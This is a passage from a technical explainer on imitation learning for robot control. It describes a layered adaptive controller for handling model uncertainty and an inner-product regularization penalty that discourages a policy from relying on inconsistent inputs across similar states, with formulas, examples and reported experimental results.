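$$\text{total gap}\;\le\;\text{gap due to imperfect imitation}+\text{gap due to uncertainty about the system}.$$

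The first part compares student and teacher in a model of the system. The second compares the student's behavior in that model with its behavior on the real system, where there may be wind, worn parts or an unexpected starting position.

A different layer of the controller handles each part. The upper layer is a student trained with TaSIL, an earlier method that accounts for how small policy errors affect later states. The lower layer is an adaptive controller that adds corrections to the student's commands to keep the real system close to the motion the model predicts. It needs no training, and the engineer doesn't have to add disturbances to the student's data or change how the student is trained.

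The size of the set still matters, but its role is different. The lower layer comes with a guaranteed limit on how far the distribution of real states can be from the predicted one, and a planner can use this limit to decide how much clearance it needs. If the real car might be 40 centimetres from its predicted position, the planned path has to stay at least that far from the kerb. If the limit were 10 centimetres, the path could run much closer. Gahlawat and colleagues argue that common descriptions of uncertainty, such as fixed bounds, introduce "substantial conservatism" into control.

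The guarantee requires the engineer to know limits on how large the unmodelled effects can be. It also requires the modelled system to be stable under the teacher's control, meaning that runs from different starting points converge. Such convergence is plausible for a drone holding a course, but less so for a task with sudden contacts or a choice between two routes.

### Changing the loss instead of the data

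When no varied data are available and the engineer can't list the changes to expect, the remaining option is to change which policies training favours among those that fit the data. Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, add a penalty based on the idea that if a small change in one input doesn't affect the right action in one state, it probably shouldn't affect it in similar states either.

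Suppose the steering student receives just two numbers, its distance from the middle of the lane and the height of the hedge. In one state its steering depends only on the distance, and in another only on the hedge. Both responses may fit the recordings, but the penalty discourages the inconsistency between them.

To calculate it, let $J(s)$ be the matrix that describes how much each component of the action changes with each input in state $s$. With $n$ inputs and $m$ action components, where $n$ is larger than $m$, the method averages $J(s)^{\top}J(s)$ over a group of eight states in which the policy responds to similar inputs. If $\mu_1\ge\dots\ge\mu_n$ are the eigenvalues of that average, the penalty for the group is

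$$\frac{\mu_{m+1}+\dots+\mu_n}{\mu_1+\dots+\mu_n}.$$

If the student responds only to its distance from the middle of the lane in every state, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the penalty is zero. If half the states in a group depend only on the distance and half only on the hedge, the eigenvalues are equal and the penalty is one half. The total loss is the usual imitation loss plus a weight $\gamma$ times the average penalty. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the discount factor.)

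Older penalties make the policy less sensitive to all its inputs, including those that matter. The new penalty lets the policy respond strongly to some inputs, as long as those inputs are the same across similar states. Grouping similar states also allows the relevant inputs to change during a task. For example, a robot stacking two blocks needs to attend to the first block until it has picked that block up, and then to the second.

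Christie and colleagues tested what happens when a misleading correlation disappears. A simulated point had to move to one of two goals, and a switch in its input indicated which. During training, the irrelevant inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with the position of the correct goal, so the student could partly rely on them. The tests removed that correlation. With an ordinary neural network, the average final distance from the goal was 7.0 for cloning and 3.2 with the new penalty. With a diffusion policy, the distances were 5.2 and 2.7. The older penalties, and a version of the new penalty that treated all states as one group, produced larger errors than plain cloning.

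On a real robot arm, the penalty raised the average success rate of a diffusion policy on three manipulation tasks from 18 to 57 per cent, with the same demonstrations. The main drawback was the extra computation, which made training take 5 to 6.5 times as long in the simulated task. All the experiments used lists of numbers, such as object positions, as input, so they don't show whether the method is practical for camera images.

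The penalty also can't identify the right input by itself. A steering student that responded only to the hedge in every state would have a penalty of zero too. The imitation loss has to rule that student out, which it can do only if the hedge and the lane position sometimes disagree in the recordings. With a correlation of 0.9, they often do. If the correlation were perfect, the engineer would need at least a few demonstrations that break it, which the synthetic backgrounds were meant to provide.

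The weight $\gamma$ needs tuning, much as a mixing share does. Christie and colleagues found values between 0.1 and 0.5 effective for the moving point and the robot arm, and values about ten times smaller effective for landing a simulated drone. If the weight is too large, the penalty can dominate early in training, before the policy has learned which inputs matter, and make the policy ignore the same inputs everywhere. An engineer can choose the weight with the same constrained test, by training at several values, discarding any that exceed the permitted loss in familiar conditions, and keeping the one that performs best in changed conditions.
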